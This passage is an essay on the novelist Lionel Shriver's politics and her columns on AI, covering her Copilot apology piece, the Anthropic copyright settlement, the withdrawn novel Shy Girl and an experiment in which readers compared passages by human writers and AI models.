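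In August 2021 she went further in a Spectator column, *Would you want London to be overrun with Americans like me?* The title makes the reasonable point that numbers matter whoever the newcomers are, and Shriver had long been a patron of Population Matters, a British group concerned with population growth. But she also wrote that westerners who accept immigration on this scale are "effectively surrendering their territory without a shot fired", and called this "biologically perverse". Malik replied in the Observer, under a headline about whether Britain had to stay largely white to be British. In the Guardian, the economist Jonathan Portes wrote that an obsession with migration figures was about more than numbers. Shriver's wording invited both replies, because biology is irrelevant to an argument about crowding and matters only if people's claim to a place comes from their ancestry.

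### A contrarian among novelists

Shriver's party politics are mixed, and her statements in 2016 and 2022 don't match the "Trump supporter" label that appears in search engines. She backed Brexit and describes her views on tax, the European Union and affirmative action as libertarian. After the 2016 American election she said that Donald Trump "has no real convictions, beyond how great he is". In September 2022, in an open letter published by spiked, she called herself a lifelong Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020, then endorsed Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, for president. She praised his record on Covid and his ban on teaching critical race theory in schools, but disagreed with him about abortion.

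That same year she collected her journalism in *Abominations*, subtitled *Selected Essays from a Career of Courting Self-Destruction*. In the introduction she lists some of her views she considers unpopular or "downright dangerous": support for Brexit, and opposition to lockdowns, affirmative action, soaring national debts and uncontrolled mass immigration. Power answers that these opinions are "mildly right of centre" and appear in mainstream newspapers all the time. He also thinks they come from irritation rather than coherent ideas.

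Power is right about the danger but less convincing about the incoherence. Most of the list follows from a fairly ordinary libertarian preference for a smaller state and dislike of sorting people by group. Immigration is the exception, because a consistent libertarian would be inclined to let people move where they like, while Shriver defends the claims of the native-born as a group against individuals who want to come in. Power also says that she defends only performers, such as Kevin Spacey and Roseanne Barr, and not fellow novelists. He overlooks Cleave, whom she defended in Brisbane and who, she says, has never spoken to her since.

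Contrarianism affects how she works. She told her 2019 audience that being forbidden to do something makes her want to do it, and that her next novel would therefore include an "absolutely unbearable" Nigerian-American diversity hire. This is a bad way to choose a character, because it lets her critics determine the choice. But her opinions don't shift in response to her opponents. They have been fairly settled for years, and they look rebellious mainly beside those of other novelists. She said she knew no fiction writer in London who supported Brexit, which won 52% of the national vote. When the Penguin column made her notorious in publishing, she reported that many Spectator readers had written to say they agreed with her.

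## What has Shriver written about ChatGPT, Copilot and AI fiction, and does it hold up?

Shriver has written far less about AI than about immigration or identity politics. Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the summer of 2026, The Spectator's author pages list three columns by her on the subject. One is about Google's image generator, one about Microsoft's writing assistant Copilot, and one about machine-written novels. She mentions ChatGPT only in passing, in the last one. None of the columns is about the larger dangers AI researchers argue over, such as AI that helps people build weapons or that people can't control.

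Copilot, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude all run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to requests. A model first learns to predict which words are likely to come next, and further training pushes it towards the kinds of answer people want.

The earliest column, *Gemini AI exposes the progressive playbook* (2024), has little to do with writing. Users had found that Google's Gemini would draw black Vikings and black popes but hardly ever a white man, and Google withdrew the image generator to fix it. Shriver found the pictures hilarious and blamed the bot's "overlords", the people who built it. The pictures were absurd and her laughter was fair, but her target was the same as in her columns on diversity policies.

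### Two hours with Copilot

Shriver's *How I took on Microsoft's AI* (8 February 2025) is a comic account of the two hours she spent trying to get Copilot out of Microsoft Word, where it had appeared after an update. It kept offering to write her drafts. An editing button scored her text on "inclusiveness", though she says she needed a score on "antisocial hostility". When she told a Microsoft help bot that she would kill herself if she couldn't remove Copilot, it repeatedly gave her contact details for the Samaritans and would not answer anything else. Finally she asked Copilot itself, which was surprisingly helpful. Microsoft had made the assistant easier to disable in a newer version of Word, and after more updating and rebooting she found a box to untick.

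Her complaint is fair. It should take people only a minute or so to switch off a feature they never asked for, whether or not it writes well.

She then prompted Copilot for an apology, which takes up about two-thirds of the column. Copilot describes the notion that it could write better than Shriver as "quite frankly, absurd", and says AI "can never supplant the depth and richness of the human experience". Shriver calls this "obsequiousness". Still, the headline says she won, and the column ends with Copilot's signature and no comment from her.

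The apology is no evidence of what AI can or can't do. A language model produces text to suit the request, and an apology to an angry novelist calls for praise of the novelist and abuse of the machine. If Shriver had asked for a victory speech, Copilot could have written one about the end of human authorship, which would have been no better as evidence. People have written a great deal about machines lacking a heart, and a model can repeat it without having examined its own limits. The letter also includes a complaint that Apple replaced iPhoto with a worse program, which has nothing to do with Microsoft and was presumably Shriver's own grievance. There are also congratulations on 17 books, the total she gave in *Why publishers are such cowards*, a Spectator column from early 2023, before *Mania* came out.

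The letter is better evidence of how Copilot wrote in February 2025. It includes the line "Your 17 books stand as a beacon of that truth", which Shriver would never have let through. But one reply to one prompt is a small sample, and a request for an apology was unlikely to produce anyone's best writing.

### The argument of March 2026

Shriver's *We've already given up on novels* (2026), published on 28 March, is a much better column because she takes AI seriously. It starts with a notice she received late in 2025 that Anthropic was settling a class action by authors whose books it had used without permission. A website confirmed that 11 of hers were among them. At about $3,000 a book, she might get $33,000, less costs and fees. She felt she was "being bought off" to assist in her own replacement, since a teenager might soon ask AI for the first chapter of a novel in her style.

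Shriver says she should write the next one herself, for now, because she might get caught if she didn't. She gives the example of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that its publisher withdrew. But she argues that most genres follow formulas, that publishing has always put out plenty of human "slop", and that a program can learn the storytelling rules of even literary fiction. If a model learns to write novels that nobody can tell from those that take ten years to write, she sees no reason for readers to mind. She also dismisses the idea of protecting writers' jobs. If the world no longer needs novelists, she says, they should "accept our P45s", the forms British workers get when they leave a job.

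It does depress Shriver that AI fiction implies the imagination is "officially exhausted" and literature is now a finite stock of books from which machines will produce minor variations for ever. She finds it worse that machine prose in novels hardly matters because so few people care about novels. A new Jonathan Franzen novel used to be an event, she writes, but now "Jonathan Franzen himself isn't Jonathan Franzen any more". She says younger writers won't develop a talent that earns them nothing, though she blames this more on dwindling readership than on AI.

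She ends by defending the novel, which can put readers inside a consciousness looking out, whereas film and television audiences look at characters. She says fiction may therefore be the best medium for expressing "the experience of being human", which makes AI fiction "especially ironic".

### What the $33,000 is for

Shriver joked that after fees she might be able to afford a packet of felt-tip pens, but she should get much more than that. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The authors' lawyers had agreed to ask for no more than 25% of that, plus expenses, and the judge granted their request only in part. Even a full 25% fee would only reduce her $33,000 to $24,750.

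Her publishers may take a larger share. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) gives an even split between author and publisher as the default for ordinary trade books, which would leave her $12,375. These figures are approximate, since administration costs will lower them slightly and unclaimed books may raise them. Claimants share the fund, and nearly 9% of the listed works were still unclaimed in April 2026. The Guild says an author should normally get the whole payment for a book whose rights had reverted before 10 August 2022, the later of Anthropic's two download dates.

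The split has annoyed many authors. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes one who gets nothing for three books because the publisher never registered their copyright, and who must share the payment for the two it did register.

Shriver's account of what the money is for is less well supported. She writes that the website verified that her books "had been used as silage" for a language model. The court order defines the class more narrowly, by the books in two pirate libraries that Anthropic downloaded, LibGen and PiLiMi. A place on the list shows only that the company took a pirated copy of a book, though Shriver may well be right that it also trained a model on hers.

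The difference matters because, according to Record of Record, the judge who first heard the case ruled that training AI on legally acquired books is fair use, which needs no permission, but piracy is not. On that reasoning, if Anthropic had bought the 11 books, Shriver would have earned a royalty on each but no settlement.

She also hasn't signed away as much as "bought off" suggests. Members of the class give up their claims over past copying, but they keep any claims over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. She could still sue if Claude reproduced chapters of *Kevin*. The teenager with the imitation Shriver would be harder to stop, because copyright protects an author's words but not her style. Shriver said in Brisbane that her trade was picking pockets, so she can hardly object to imitation itself, and in this column she mostly doesn't.

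The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, but payments were slow. In early September the administrator sent claimants a summary of their claims and of who else had claimed each book. Authors and publishers who disagree about the split have 60 days to reach an agreement. If they don't, the administrator tries to broker a deal, and a court-appointed special master decides any remaining disputes. Nobody is paid for a disputed book until the dispute is resolved.

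### *Shy Girl* and the detectors

In Shriver's account, Hachette bought the self-published novel *Shy Girl* in 2025 and released it in Britain, where many readers complained online that the prose had all the hallmarks of AI. Early in 2026 the detection program Pangram rated the text 78% AI-generated, and the New York Times got broadly similar results with similar software. Hachette discontinued the British edition and cancelled the American one. The author says she hired an editor who apparently used AI, an explanation Shriver compares to blaming an imaginary friend.

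The explanation may be false, but the software can't show whether it is. Pangram's figure is an estimate of how much of the prose was machine-generated, and it doesn't identify who used the machine. A second program built in a similar way may make the same mistakes. Early drafts or correspondence with the editor would be much better evidence. But Hachette didn't need to prove who was to blame before withdrawing a book whose prose it could no longer vouch for.

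### Never, or any day now?

Shriver's colleagues disagree about whether machines can write good fiction. In *AI is the end of writing*, published in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Sean Thomas wrote that "all writing is an algorithm" and predicted that computers would soon do it better than people.

The Spectator's *AI will never write good fiction* (2025) takes the opposite view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just shown off a story about grief written by a new model. The article compares the story to the output of a 19th-century machine, built by a Quaker called John Clark, that composed lines of Latin verse. The lines scanned and were grammatical but had no artistry. The article argues that Altman's bot does the same thing on a larger scale, and that one might as well cut up a dictionary and throw the words on the floor.

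The comparison is a bad one because Clark's machine fitted words into a fixed metre, while a language model chooses each word based on all those before it, which is why the story about grief held together. The word "never" also doesn't fit the article's own admission that the story had "moments of surface sheen", or its question about who will be able to tell merely competent human writing from merely competent AI writing.

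It has a better point about pretence. People do pass off a chatbot's story as their own, whereas spreadsheet users don't claim to have done the sums themselves. This would explain why readers might feel cheated by *Shy Girl* even though, as Shriver notes, it had a respectable 3.5 stars on Goodreads. She mentions only briefly that some readers want AI prose labelled, as if this were a minor matter.

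Her own position is somewhere between her colleagues'. In March 2025 Thomas wrote another essay, "Good riddance to literary fiction", and Shriver replied in *Don't write off literary fiction yet* (2025) that she agreed with most of it. She agreed that literary novelists get less attention than they used to, that prizes sell fewer books, and that too many authors think themselves above plot. She defended literary fiction on one ground, that only its prose distinguishes it from commercial fiction: "It's all about language." That argument became awkward a year later, when she had to defend fiction against language models.

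### What readers choose when nobody tells them

The best-known experiment on this came out between her two columns on fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers trained in graduate creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same task. Readers then compared the passages in pairs and chose the better one, without knowing where they came from.

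When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for choosing the AI's version was 0.16 on faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 on quality, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers gave ChatGPT extra training on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages, with odds ratios of 8.16 on style and 1.87 on quality. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author.

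The experiment supports Shriver's suspicion that a machine could plausibly imitate her, at least for a page. It also undermines her reason for not trying it herself. The best AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from the specially trained model. A novelist who prompted a chatbot might well get caught, but one who trained a model probably wouldn't. Literary judges may already be missing some AI-generated fiction, since Prospect's podcast episode *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* is about literary prizes going to apparently AI-generated stories.

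None of this shows that readers would prefer a whole novel by a machine. A 450-word passage tests sentences, but the most effective thing in *Kevin* is a fact about Franklin that Eva withholds for hundreds of pages. The experiment can't show whether a model could plan that, and the models it used are already old.

### Is the imagination exhausted?

Shriver's gloomiest claim is that AI fiction implies "we've already achieved the achievable" in storytelling. That doesn't follow, because skillful imitation shows that an author has habits. Good parodists have shown this for centuries without anyone concluding that the novel was finished. An essay for The Booker Prizes argues that readers value literary novelists partly for a consistent voice, which is "by definition, replicable to some degree". The model in Chakrabarty's experiment also needed an author's complete works, which someone had to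 write first, before it could win over the experts.

Shriver assumes that machines will only ever produce variations on the existing canon, which would leave everything else for people to write. If she is wrong and a model writes something new, then there was still something new to write. The Booker essay describes such a case, in which an AI wins the prize in 2040 with a novel that feels original and that nobody can trace to any single author. That would be bad news for novelists, but it would hardly mean that there was no new fiction left to write.

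Her worry about younger writers is more serious, and her own career supports it better than the column does. Publishers kept taking a chance on her for 16 years and six poorly selling novels before *Kevin*. They may be less patient with a beginner if, as she suggests, a computer can produce the profitable genres more cheaply. Shriver puts most of the blame on falling readership, for which she offers no figures, and she is oddly quick to play down AI's part. Her refusal to protect writers' jobs fits her libertarian politics. But she also regrets, as a reader, the books those writers will never write, and that loss falls on readers, whose jobs are not at stake.

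### A mind from the inside

The end of the column is the best thing Shriver has written about AI. She is right that novels can put a reader inside someone else's head, which is difficult to do in film, as Ramsay's version of *Kevin* showed. This is also a stronger defence of fiction than the one about language, because here she explains what the language is for.

It doesn't prove a machine can't do it. Shriver has always insisted that writers needn't have lived what they describe, and she wrote Eva without ever having had a child. She could rightly reply that she at least started with a mind of her own, but readers can judge only the words on the page, and some expert readers have already preferred the machine's in short passages.

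The better objection is that many readers take a novel as one person's attempt to tell another what life is like, and they would feel cheated to learn that no person wrote it, however good the sentences were. Shriver clearly feels this herself, since she finds AI fiction ironic. But earlier in the same column she asks why readers should be put off by a machine's novel if they can't tell the difference. If fiction matters because it expresses the experience of being human, readers have a good reason to be put off even when they can't tell.
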